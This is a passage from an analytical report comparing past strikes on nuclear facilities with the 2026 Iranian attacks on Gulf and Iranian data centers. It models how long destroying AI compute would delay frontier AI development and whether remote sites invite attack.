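| Fordow, 2025 | 20–32 km from Qom | Uranium, no reactor | Halls 80–90 m underground | Same as Natanz | The United States bombed the plant, and Israel then hit its access roads |
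| Bushehr, 1984–88 | 15 km from the city of Bushehr | Reactor under construction | Above ground | Already at war with Iraq | Iraq bombed it repeatedly |
| Bushehr, 2025–26 | 15 km from the city of Bushehr | Hot power reactor | Above ground, in a strong containment building | Same as Natanz in 2025; much wider attacks in 2026 | No known hit on the reactor, but projectiles landed nearby in 2026 |
| Lanzhou, 1963–64 | Outskirts of the city | Uranium, no reactor | Above ground | Large army near American allies | The United States held back |
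| Lop Nur, 1963–64 | Over 200 km from any large city | Test site, not yet used | Open desert | Same as Lanzhou | The United States held back |
| Yongbyon, 1994 | 90 km from Pyongyang, with smaller towns nearer | Highly radioactive spent fuel | Above ground, with air defenses | Artillery within range of Seoul | The United States held back |
| Kahuta, 1982–87 | 30 km from Islamabad | Uranium, no reactor | Air defenses | Aircraft that could strike Indian nuclear sites | India held back |

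Nuclear sites did not have to be isolated to be attacked. Iran, Israel and the United States each bombed the Tuwaitha nuclear center, where Osirak stood, between 1980 and 1991. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah plant on the edge of Baghdad to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. One missile hit a hotel in the city and killed two people. In 2025 Israel and the United States attacked the Isfahan complex, which is at the edge of a large city.

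Isolation was also not enough to get a site bombed. Lop Nur and Yongbyon were more remote than Osirak, and the United States spared both. Algeria built a reactor on the thinly populated plains south of Algiers, and some analysts suspected that it wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann says Israel left Algeria's program alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war against each other, which made an Algerian bomb less threatening.

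The owner's power to retaliate fits the cases somewhat better. Each country that avoided an attack could have done serious harm to the attacker or its allies, while Iraq in 1981 was busy with another war. But Israel bombed Syria despite its chemical weapons, and Iran despite its missiles. An attacker also can't assume that a weak country will never retaliate. Iran Watch's *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* treats Iraq's failed missile attack on Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 as delayed retaliation for Osirak, although Iraq had other reasons to attack Israel by then.

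Isolation might still make an attacker more willing to strike. Bushehr is a useful test of whether distance or radiation matters more, because the plant's distance from the city never changed. Iraq bombed it at least seven times between 1984 and 1988, before it had a working reactor. Israel did not bomb it in 2025, when the reactor was operating. The danger of fallout is a plausible explanation for the difference, but not the only one, since Iraq was bombing Iranian industry of all kinds in the 1980s.

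The risk of releasing radioactive material does not always prevent an attack on a reactor, even near a city. In January 1991, General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Iraq's two operating reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, were "both gone." These were research reactors, and the larger had a heat output of about 5 megawatts, compared with roughly 3,000 at Bushehr. The attackers seem to have accepted the risk of a small release, but the potential release from Bushehr was hundreds of times larger.

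Attackers have also gone ahead with a mission but changed its details to reduce civilian deaths. In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water, a material Germany wanted for its nuclear research. They chose a Sunday morning sailing because it usually carried fewer passengers, but 14 Norwegians still died. Israel timed its raid on Osirak for a similar reason. Both decisions show concern about civilian deaths, but neither shows that a remote location made the attack acceptable.

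Isolation probably makes some attacks easier to approve, but none of these cases shows a government attacking a site because it was remote, or sparing one because of the people living around it. Such evidence could be missing because military planners may drop an urban target before any minister discusses it and leave no public record of the reason. If this happens often, isolation affects which targets leaders consider, and studies of cabinet debates will miss it. Israel may have spared the small research reactor in central Tehran in 2025 because planners ruled it out this way.

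### Which attacks other governments condemned

Other governments' reactions have not depended much on how many people died. Israel killed about 11 people at Osirak in 1981, and the Security Council and the IAEA both condemned the attack. One Iraqi raid on Bushehr in November 1987 killed ten people by Iran's count, but neither body directly condemned Iraq. Iran's raid on Tuwaitha in 1980 drew almost no reaction, and even Iraq did not raise it at the UN.

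The reaction to an attack depended partly on whether it came during a war. Israel was not fighting Iraq in 1981, so its raid stood out, while diplomats treated Iraq's bombing of Bushehr as a small part of a terrible war that they wanted to end. Iraq's diplomats also influenced the reaction by keeping attention on the Israeli raid for years, while Iraq itself bombed Iranian reactors. At a 1985 conference to review the NPT, Iraq proposed a resolution condemning Israel, and Iran demanded changes to cover the attacks on Bushehr. The delegates compromised by attaching both countries' statements to the final document.

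Condemnation is less likely when the victim stays silent or the attacker has powerful friends. Syria barely complained in 2007 because it was hiding a reactor. In 1991 the United States said the Security Council had authorized its war against Iraq. While the bombing continued, Iraq would not tell the IAEA what had happened to its nuclear material. No government is known to have complained to the UN or the IAEA about the 1991 attacks on Iraq's nuclear sites.

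A site's legal standing also affects how governments react to an attack, though it does not guarantee a reaction. In 1981 Israel, which had not joined the NPT, attacked a member in good standing, so governments could defend the inspection system by condemning Israel. The three sites that the United States bombed in 2025 were also under safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Security Council did not condemn that attack, but Iran was already in breach of its obligations.

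Danger to the public probably mattered more when Russian forces attacked and seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in 2022. Governments widely condemned the attack, and many stressed the risk of a radioactive release. But they were also condemning the invasion, so it is hard to say how strongly they would have reacted to the danger at the plant alone.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of condemnation deters attacks, yet Indian officials gave it as a reason for sparing Kahuta. It may dissuade a government that already has other doubts but have little effect on one that believes its survival is at stake. Attackers have at least offered justifications, and the United States in particular has presented its attacks as upholding the nonproliferation system.

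The laws of war give nuclear sites only limited protection. Article 56 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations when an attack could release radiation and cause "severe losses among the civilian population." It does not mention enrichment plants or research reactors. Israel never signed the agreement, and the United States and Iran signed but did not ratify it. Even where the rule applies, a power station far from any town may get less protection than one beside a city, because an attack on it is less likely to cause severe civilian losses.

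## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. There are no public reports of deaths at the three sites, but people in the Gulf lost access to banking and other everyday services. In mid-September Amazon said it could not recover some of its customers' data.

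Iran said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. No official on either side of the war seems to have cited a low risk to civilians as a reason for choosing a data center.

### The attack on Amazon

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computing power and storage. It divides each of its regions into "availability zones," separate groups of data centers, so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one place. The UAE region has three zones.

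AWS first said only that "objects" had struck a data center and caused sparks and a fire. About 60 AWS services went down in the region, according to 404 Media. On March 2, AWS acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had hit close to its Bahrain site, as quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting did further damage.

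Iran probably meant to hit the two Emirati sites. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, considers this highly likely because Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely. It is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the data center in Bahrain. RUSI attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike, while Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or had a different target.

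The timing shows no obvious effort to spare the staff. RUSI says the drones struck the UAE sites before sunrise, but in its first post Amazon put one impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which was mid-afternoon in the UAE. Large data centers also have people on duty around the clock, so an attacker can't wait for everyone to go home, the way Israel tried to at Osirak.

RUSI's claim that Iran was the first to physically attack a public cloud company's data centers seems right. Microsoft reported that Russia hit a Ukrainian government data center with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion. Some accounts instead trace attacks of this kind to June 2025, when an Iranian missile landed beside a technology park in Beersheba, in southern Israel, injuring several people and damaging apartment buildings. The Ukrainian strike is a better precedent, because Microsoft has an office in the park,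 not a data center, and there is no public evidence that the missile interrupted the company's cloud services.

### Lost services and lost data

People in the UAE could not use many apps that ran on Amazon's cloud, including banking and food delivery apps, and businesses and payment systems also had trouble. AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage," according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Service in the UAE was still unreliable eleven days after the attack. Later in March, drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again, and Amazon again urged customers to move their work elsewhere, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

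On September 15, AWS said it could not restore anything that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the whole Bahrain region was also effectively offline, with damage in several zones. AWS was replacing the equipment and promised an update "in the coming months," but gave no date for reopening.

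Most customers had recovered much sooner. AWS said they had set up again in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy out. The harm to each customer therefore depended largely on whether it had a second copy somewhere safe. RUSI points out that the attack weakens the case for keeping important data inside a country's borders, as many governments want. A bank that is allowed to store its records only in the UAE has fewer places to move them when the UAE is under attack.

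It is unclear whether the attack physically hurt anyone. Amazon did not disclose whether any of its staff were injured, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026). There are no public reports that the outages killed anyone, although such deaths would be hard to trace.

Under the laws of war, an attacker must weigh the civilian deaths, injuries and damage it expects against the military advantage. According to Just Security, harm to people's health would count if an outage caused it by shutting down critical medical services. A customer in Dubai losing access to a bank account would not count, unless the loss led to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled how to treat cases in between, where a system stops working but nobody is hurt.

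An attacker also has little chance of predicting this kind of harm. A military planner can count the houses around a data center in a satellite photograph, but cloud companies do not publish which hospitals or banks use each building. They can also move a customer's work between sites. According to RUSI, most governments do not know in detail which of their own critical services depend on which data centers.

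### What Iran said it wanted

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. An article in Just Security questioned how bombing the buildings would reveal that role. It added that the law requires an attacker to establish that a target is military before striking it.

On July 21, two weeks after fighting resumed, Iran fired missiles at Amazon's Bahrain site. This time Iran said Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article in Egypt Independent. Satellite images showed extensive damage.

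Amazon shares an American military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) says the cloud that hosted Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. It cites reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help identify targets in Iran, and notes that Claude runs on Amazon's infrastructure. But Amazon has data centers in many countries, so this does not show that the ones in the Gulf did any of the work. Just Security found no public evidence that any military was using the sites Iran hit in March. American rules generally require military data to stay in the United States or on American bases, though they allow exceptions.

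RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites were doing military work. It suggests three motives, possibly combined, for the March attack. Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and hurt American technology companies, to damage or learn about its enemies' military capabilities, and to disrupt ordinary life so that people felt the war.

If disruption was one of the aims, the attackers intended some of the harm to civilians. Israel's planners in 1981 wanted to avoid civilian deaths in Baghdad, whereas an attacker that wants to pressure a government may choose a data center because so many people depend on it. It would then matter very little whether the surrounding land was empty.

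None of these motives is preventive. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022 to sell general cloud services, and there is no public evidence that either was training a frontier AI model. Iran could not have stopped the United States from developing advanced AI by hitting them, and did not claim to be trying. It was retaliating in a war that had started the day before. The attacks show that a government will bomb data centers, but they do not test MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

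### Strikes on computing sites in Iran

On March 11 a strike in Tehran hit a data center of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays much of Iran's military. The Jerusalem Post reported that the damage would probably stop the bank from paying salaries for a time. Iran International reported in *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) that the strike destroyed the building.

Iranian media blamed the United States and Israel for a strike on a Tehran bank that night and said it had killed an unspecified number of staff, according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the attackers had bombed a bank branch "while full of employees." If these accounts describe the same building, as seems likely, people died in an attack on a data center in 2026. The apparent purpose was again to weaken an enemy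 already at war, this time by interrupting soldiers' pay.

The CNN article says the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to Iran's attacks in the Gulf. It does not name the site or give a date, so this may have been the Bank Sepah strike or a different one.

The best candidate for an attack on AI development was the April 6 bombing of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, Iran's leading science and engineering school. The university said in an open letter that a "direct US-Israeli airstrike" had destroyed servers and decades of research data at its computing center (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). Iranian authorities described one of the damaged buildings as an AI center. The university had spent two years training AI models in Persian, and its president, Masoud Tajrishi, said the enemy "did not want us to achieve AI technology," according to Al Jazeera's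 *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*.

Tajrishi had no special knowledge of why the attackers chose the university, and the United States and Israel gave no official reason. According to state media reports cited in The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026), the attackers targeted the university's mosque as well as its information technology center. A wish to stop AI research would not explain why they would target the mosque. The strike was part of a much wider campaign. Iran's science minister said attacks had affected more than 30 universities, and the sites hit included a medical research institute, a photonics laboratory and a satellite laboratory. The strike may have been preventive, meant to set back Iranian science in general, including AI, but this is unproven, and there is little evidence that the attackers feared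 a Persian language model.

### Lists of companies and a threat to Stargate

Around the time of the Bank Sepah strike, the Iranian news agency Tasnim, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guard, published a list of roughly 30 sites belonging to companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Euronews (2026) reported that the list included ordinary company offices and that several of the sites were in Dubai and Tel Aviv. Tasnim said Iran's range of possible targets was growing as the war spread to infrastructure.

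On March 31 the Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies and accused American technology and AI firms of helping to plan and track assassinations, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The Guard promised to destroy an American company for every further assassination. Amazon, which Iran had already attacked, was not on the list. G42, the Abu Dhabi firm leading the UAE's largest AI project, was one of two Gulf companies on it.

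The Guard told employees of the 18 companies to leave their workplaces and warned residents within a kilometer, Quartz reported. This is the closest Iran came to addressing the danger to people nearby. A warning can save lives, but it can also frighten people and empty offices even if no attack follows. The warning is not evidence that Iran chose the sites because few people lived nearby.

In early April, Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi. A military spokesman said that if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants, Iran would respond with the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology facilities in Israel and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE*.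 The accompanying video showed a satellite view of the Stargate site. A ceasefire took effect within days, and there is no public report of an Iranian attack on the campus.

Stargate, a large, expensive and unfinished AI project, looks more like Osirak than Amazon's sites do. But Begin wanted to destroy Osirak whatever else Iraq did, while Iran offered to spare Stargate if the United States did not attack Iranian power plants. Iran was threatening the data center to deter that attack, and a government determined to stop the project would not have offered to spare it.

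In July, *Генштаб ВС Ирана заявил об уничтожении крупного дата-центра в ОАЭ* (Рудич, 2026) reported an Iranian general's claim that Iran had destroyed a huge data center in the UAE that had been built over two decades with American, Israeli and European help. The general may have been exaggerating the damage from March, since Amazon's UAE region was only four years old. In October, Iran again threatened to destroy data centers and AI facilities in the Gulf, according to Republika's *Iran Ancam Hancurkan Pusat Data dan Fasilitas AI di Teluk* (2026).

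### How close were the sites to people?

Amazon does not publish the addresses of its data centers, and journalists have reported little about how far the damaged ones were from homes. The sites in Tehran are easier to locate.

| Site | Surroundings | Reported casualties | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE, March 1 | At least one site in Abu Dhabi; distance from homes not public | Amazon did not say | Possible support for enemy forces |
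| Amazon, Bahrain, March and July | Small, densely populated country; distance from homes not public | None reported | In July, cloud services for American military intelligence |
| Bank Sepah, March 11 | In Tehran | Staff killed, according to Iranian media | None reported |
| Sharif University, April 6 | Campus in Tehran | None reported | None |
| Unnamed Iranian data center | Not public | Not public | Response to Iran's attacks, according to CNN |
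| Stargate UAE, threatened in April | Desert on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, near an air base | No known attack | To deter attacks on Iranian power plants |

Attackers were willing to hit computing sites in the middle of a capital city. Sharif had no reported casualties because classes had moved online, not because the campus was remote. Iranian officials said people were at work at Bank Sepah when it was hit. As with the nuclear plants, casualties depended heavily on who was in the building.

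Iran threatened Stargate, the most isolated site in the table, but did not attack it. One unattacked construction site is far too little evidence to conclude that isolation protects a data center. Land with few homes can also be close to military targets. Stargate is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

### How companies and governments responded

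Amazon advised its customers to leave the affected regions but said it remained committed to Bahrain and the UAE. Other companies became more cautious. The Wall Street Journal article *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, which was supposed to be Stargate's first tenant, had still not signed a lease. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress" with the UAE.

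Insurance has become a serious obstacle. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were reconsidering their projects and that some insurers did not want to take on certain risks. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East. He said people had assumed before the war that the United States could build data centers with its allies there if it struggled to build enough at home.

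The American government was already bombing Iran when Amazon was attacked, so its response is hard to separate from the rest of the war. Apart from the strike on an Iranian data center that CNN reported, there is no public sign that it responded specifically to the attacks on Amazon. Its behavior is therefore a poor guide to what it would do if a country attacked a frontier data center in peacetime, especially one on American soil.

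The UAE has made the largest known change of plan. Stargate is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt AI campus that the government originally wanted to build on a single site of about 26 square kilometers. Emirati officials began to revise the design after the attacks, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times that cites six unnamed people. The project will now probably consist of several data centers spread around the country. Officials are considering air defenses, stronger concrete and underground buildings, and they may put the most sensitive data inside mountains.

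The new sites are meant to make the project harder to destroy, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to leave data centers exposed. Nobody quoted in the report said the new sites should be farther from homes. The plan may still change, since Reuters could not establish how close it was to approval or what it would cost. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. The first phase is expected to stay near the air base, with some added protection.

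## How long would destroying compute delay AI development?

Nobody has reported that the 2026 attacks interrupted the training of a frontier AI model, so estimates of how long a strike would delay AI come from modeling. In a quantitative model published online in mid-2026, even extensive attacks on compute delayed the United States or China by only about one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of no more than three years in any scenario. The attacked country could recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving compute to a single project.

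These numbers are rough, but little information was available before. In 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed as an open question how long a country would need to produce AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of capability.

### How the model works

The model uses "effective compute," which is physical computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. If researchers learn to train an equally good AI model with half the calculations, their effective compute doubles without any new chips. The author picked levels of effective compute that might be enough for milestones such as superintelligence, then calculated the delay as the difference between when each country would reach them with and without an attack.

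The forecast of global compute growth comes from Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The author estimated each country's share by combining other estimates with data from Epoch AI, which tracks AI chips and data centers. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute. Its share falls to 9% by the time of the attack, because the author expects the United States to cut off some of China's chip imports, smuggling and remote access.

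The AI Futures Project also supplied the model of software progress. In that model, more compute lets researchers run more experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do research, which speeds up the development of better methods.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. These shares look reasonable, but data on individual sites are less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems. Because it relies on public information, the dataset could omit secret ones.

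The author varied how much compute the attacker destroys, whether the attacker also hits chip production, and whether the attacks continue:

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50–90% of the country's existing compute, once | Very little |
| Minimal, chip production only | Much of the future supply of chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
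| Medium | Existing compute and chip production together | Similar peak, but later attacks still work fairly well |
| Maximal | Chip production, 90% of existing compute, then 90% of new compute every month | Much larger than a single attack |

The range of one to five years is therefore probably too high for an attack on data centers alone. If attacking chip production would delay AI development by at most about five years, and that is nearly ten times the delay from bombing data centers, then bombing data centers would delay it by well under a year.

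An early attack delays AI development longer because the target country still depends on chips that nobody has made yet. By the last year before superintelligence, it has installed most of the compute it needs, and AI is improving software fast enough to make up for much of the missing hardware. But a government considering an early attack would have the least evidence that a rival's AI was dangerous enough to justify a war. Fuhrmann and Kreps found the same problem with nuclear programs, where the most effective strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb.

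Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria each destroyed a single reactor, whereas the model's author conservatively expects that delaying AI development by several years would require strikes on several dozen sites.

### Why losing 90% costs less time than it seems

A simple illustration shows why replacement is so fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and the total doubles every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but chip factories keep producing and the country installs new chips on its original schedule. Without the attack it would have added 100 units over the next year, and it still does:

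Compute after *t* years = 10 + 100 × (2^t − 1)

This reaches 100 when 2^t = 1.9, which gives *t* ≈ 0.93. The old level returns after about 11 months.

| Years after the attack | Compute without the attack | Compute with the attack | How far behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

Rebuilding from 10 units to 100 would take about 11 months, rather than the 3.3 years the country originally took, because its factories are much bigger now. If the attack had destroyed only 50 units, rebuilding would have taken seven months, so destroying the other 40 adds only about four months of delay.

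Compute has recently grown faster than in this example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the country would regain its old level in about eight months. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI points out that with growth like this, chips from the last two years make up a large majority of all AI compute.

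Slower growth would make the attack more effective. If compute grew by only 50% a year, recovery would take about 19 months.

The example also assumes that the country has somewhere to put the new chips. An attack on data centers also destroys buildings and power equipment, which may take longer to replace than the chips. But some chips are always waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, but that only 12 to 16 million were running. The rest would not have been in working data centers if an attack had come then.

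Research also slows by less than the loss of compute suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of pauses in AI development, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. By that rule, losing 90% of it would leave research going at about a third of its former speed:

√0.10 ≈ 0.32

This is an assumption, but a rule of thumb from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also points to a fairly short delay. The rule equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. In the example, the attack leaves the country with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had, but after a year it has more than half.

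### How recovery would differ from Iraq's

Iraq never replaced Osirak, which France declined to rebuild. AI chips, by contrast, are mass-produced, so a country that loses some can buy more if its suppliers still exist and will sell to it. Replacement is less certain for China than for the United States. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research that found China more exposed to disruptions in the chip supply chain. The strike model's author adds that if China attacked the chip production that the United States relies on, it would also severely damage its own supply.

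The government could also concentrate the surviving compute in one company. In the strike model, it gives the leading company 90% of the surviving compute and of all new compute, and the company uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels out the effect of the medium attack.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million running worldwide. If 72% of the world's compute and nearly all of OpenAI's was in the United States, OpenAI had about 15% of the compute there. The strike model assumes that the leading company initially uses 37% of its compute to serve customers, leaving 63% for research.

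Research compute before the attack: 15 × 0.63 ≈ 9.5 units

Research compute after losing 90% nationally: 100 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 9 units

The leading project would thus have almost as much research compute as before, and everyone else would have less. In practice, the nine units would be less useful, because the surviving chips would probably be spread across many smaller sites and developers would have trouble using them together for one large training run. The government would also have to take the chips from hospitals, banks and other companies already struggling with the effects of the attack.

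Seizing other companies' compute may become a less useful way to recover. Epoch AI says that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, but the leading companies are growing faster than the rest. In its illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total have about 80% within five years. A government would then gain little by seizing the rest.

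Iraq also put its effort under one man, Hussein Kamil, but not until about six years after the raid. An AI company could start using seized computers much sooner, because it would already know how to use them.

Secrecy helped Iraq a great deal, but large AI training runs are harder to hide because they need so much power and equipment. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers whether the United States could continue AI development in hardened underground data centers or spread its training across many sites. Delaney notes that this would take a lot of time, effort and money, which might let China catch up.

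*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage could slow AI but probably not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and hardware do not depend on large clusters of chips in particular places. Smaller experiments are easier to move, so outsiders might have trouble seeing how much progress a country was making after an attack, as they did with Iraq's nuclear program in the 1980s.

AI developers can also keep copies of a trained model's weights in several places, and if an attack interrupts a training run, they can resume from the last saved copy. Iraq had nothing comparable when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Iran's enriched uranium is a closer comparison, since it also preserved work done before the bombing. But uranium is useful in small amounts, while a saved model can't do research until someone has enough chips to run it.

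The developers would also keep their methods. Iraq had to learn enrichment largely from its own experiments, while an AI company's staff would be rebuilding something they had already built.

### Would the country keep racing?

It is far from certain that a country under attack will spend whatever it takes to stay on its original schedule, as the strike model assumes. Syria still had uranium after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, but it is not known to have started another.

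Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60%, if China expected American superintelligence to disempower it and had already delayed American AI by at least six months through sabotage. For the whole sequence, Delaney multiplies three judgments:

0.70 (China expects to lose its power) × 0.60 (China causes the delay) × 0.60 (the United States backs down) ≈ 0.25

These are one person's guesses, and Delaney also advised the strike model's author, so the two works are not fully independent. But they point to an important gap in the model. If an attack led to an agreement to stop, the delay would depend much more on how long the agreement lasted than on how many chips were destroyed. If the attacked country retaliated, the attacker could lose its own compute as well.

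Gan's model suggests that an agreement to pause AI development might become harder to maintain over time. In its main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After both countries have paused for two years while their compute keeps growing, the follower would need less than six months. Each side would then have less time to respond if the other secretly resumed work.

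Money could also run out. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Spending by five of the biggest American cloud companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to a June 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. They would then need outside investors, who might not want to pay for buildings that an enemy has just shown it can destroy. The attacks in the Gulf had already made some insurers reluctant.

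If frightened investors halved the supply of new compute in the worked example, recovery would take about 18 months instead of 11. A government could make up the difference, but replacing all the private money would cost roughly as much as the US defense budget. A government might well pay if it thought it was in a race for survival, but probably not if it doubted that superintelligence was coming.

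### The forecasts have changed

The strike model depends heavily on the AI Futures Project's view of software progress. The group has since shortened its timelines, but only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026). Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three authors, gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

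Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such AI would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their main new evidence came from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

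The group has also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. They later revised this to about 75%.

If the new forecast is right, an attack in 2027 could come in the last year before superintelligence, so the three-year limit would be more relevant than the five-year estimate. Attacks on chip production would also delay development less, because the country would already have most of the chips it needed. The effect of destroying data centers is harder to predict. Faster software progress would help the country make do with fewer chips, but AI systems that do research also need chips, so losing compute would slow that progress.

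A short delay would also matter more for AI than for a nuclear weapons program. In Gan's scenario, AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, and the second half of that improvement takes only about three months. An 11-month interruption would have made little difference to Iraq's bomb program, but in Gan's scenario it could decide which country developed the more advanced AI first.

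### Could an attack speed AI up?

After the 1981 strike, Iraq greatly increased the staff and money it devoted to building a bomb. The leading AI companies already spend enormous sums and compete intensely, so an attack would probably increase their effort less. But a government could quickly change who gets to use the existing compute.

In the strike model, a limited attack on chip supplies could backfire by alarming the American government into giving one project most of the country's compute. That project could then have more compute than it would have had in peacetime, even though the country as a whole had less. A stronger attack would be less likely to backfire because it would leave too little compute to redistribute.

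Whether the attack is to blame for concentrating compute depends on what the government would have done otherwise. The model's author thinks that fear of a rival's AI could lead to both strikes and nationalization. If the government was about to nationalize the country's compute anyway, the attack would not have caused the concentration, and the full loss of chips would count as delay. Judgments of the Osirak raid face the same uncertainty about what Iraq would have done without it.

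An attacker also has to consider how it could use the extra time. The model's author argues that bombing would make the struck country more distrustful and lead it to move its leading AI project into protected facilities under military control. That would make it harder to negotiate a slowdown or check whether the country was keeping to one. Researchers could still use the time to make AI safer, but much of their work needs the kind of chips the attack destroyed, and a government rushing to catch up might not give them many of the remaining ones.

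## Would remote data centers be easier to attack?

Moving data centers away from cities would probably make an attack on one slightly easier to order. For the United States and China, though, the danger of nuclear war so far exceeds the danger to people near any single site that distance could affect the decision only slightly.

### The case that distance invites attack

A leader who orders the bombing of a data center has to defend the resulting deaths to people at home and to allies. If the site is in open country, the leader expects fewer deaths, so the attack is easier to defend, both politically and morally.

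Government lawyers would also have fewer objections to striking a remote data center. The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives, and Buzatu (2026) argues in *Bombing Clouds* that commercial data centers supporting military AI may qualify in some circumstances. That could cover many sites, because, as The Intercept (2026) points out, companies known for online shopping and search now work closely with militaries. If a data center qualifies, an attacker can more easily justify the expected harm to civilians when few people live nearby. But remoteness would do little to make a peacetime attack legal. The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid as a violation of the UN Charter without mentioning any deaths.

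The country that owns the data center may also find it easier not to retaliate after a small attack. After Israel bombed Al Kibar in 2007, Bashar al-Assad could dismiss the raid partly because so few people had seen it. An attacker that expects such restraint has less reason not to strike.

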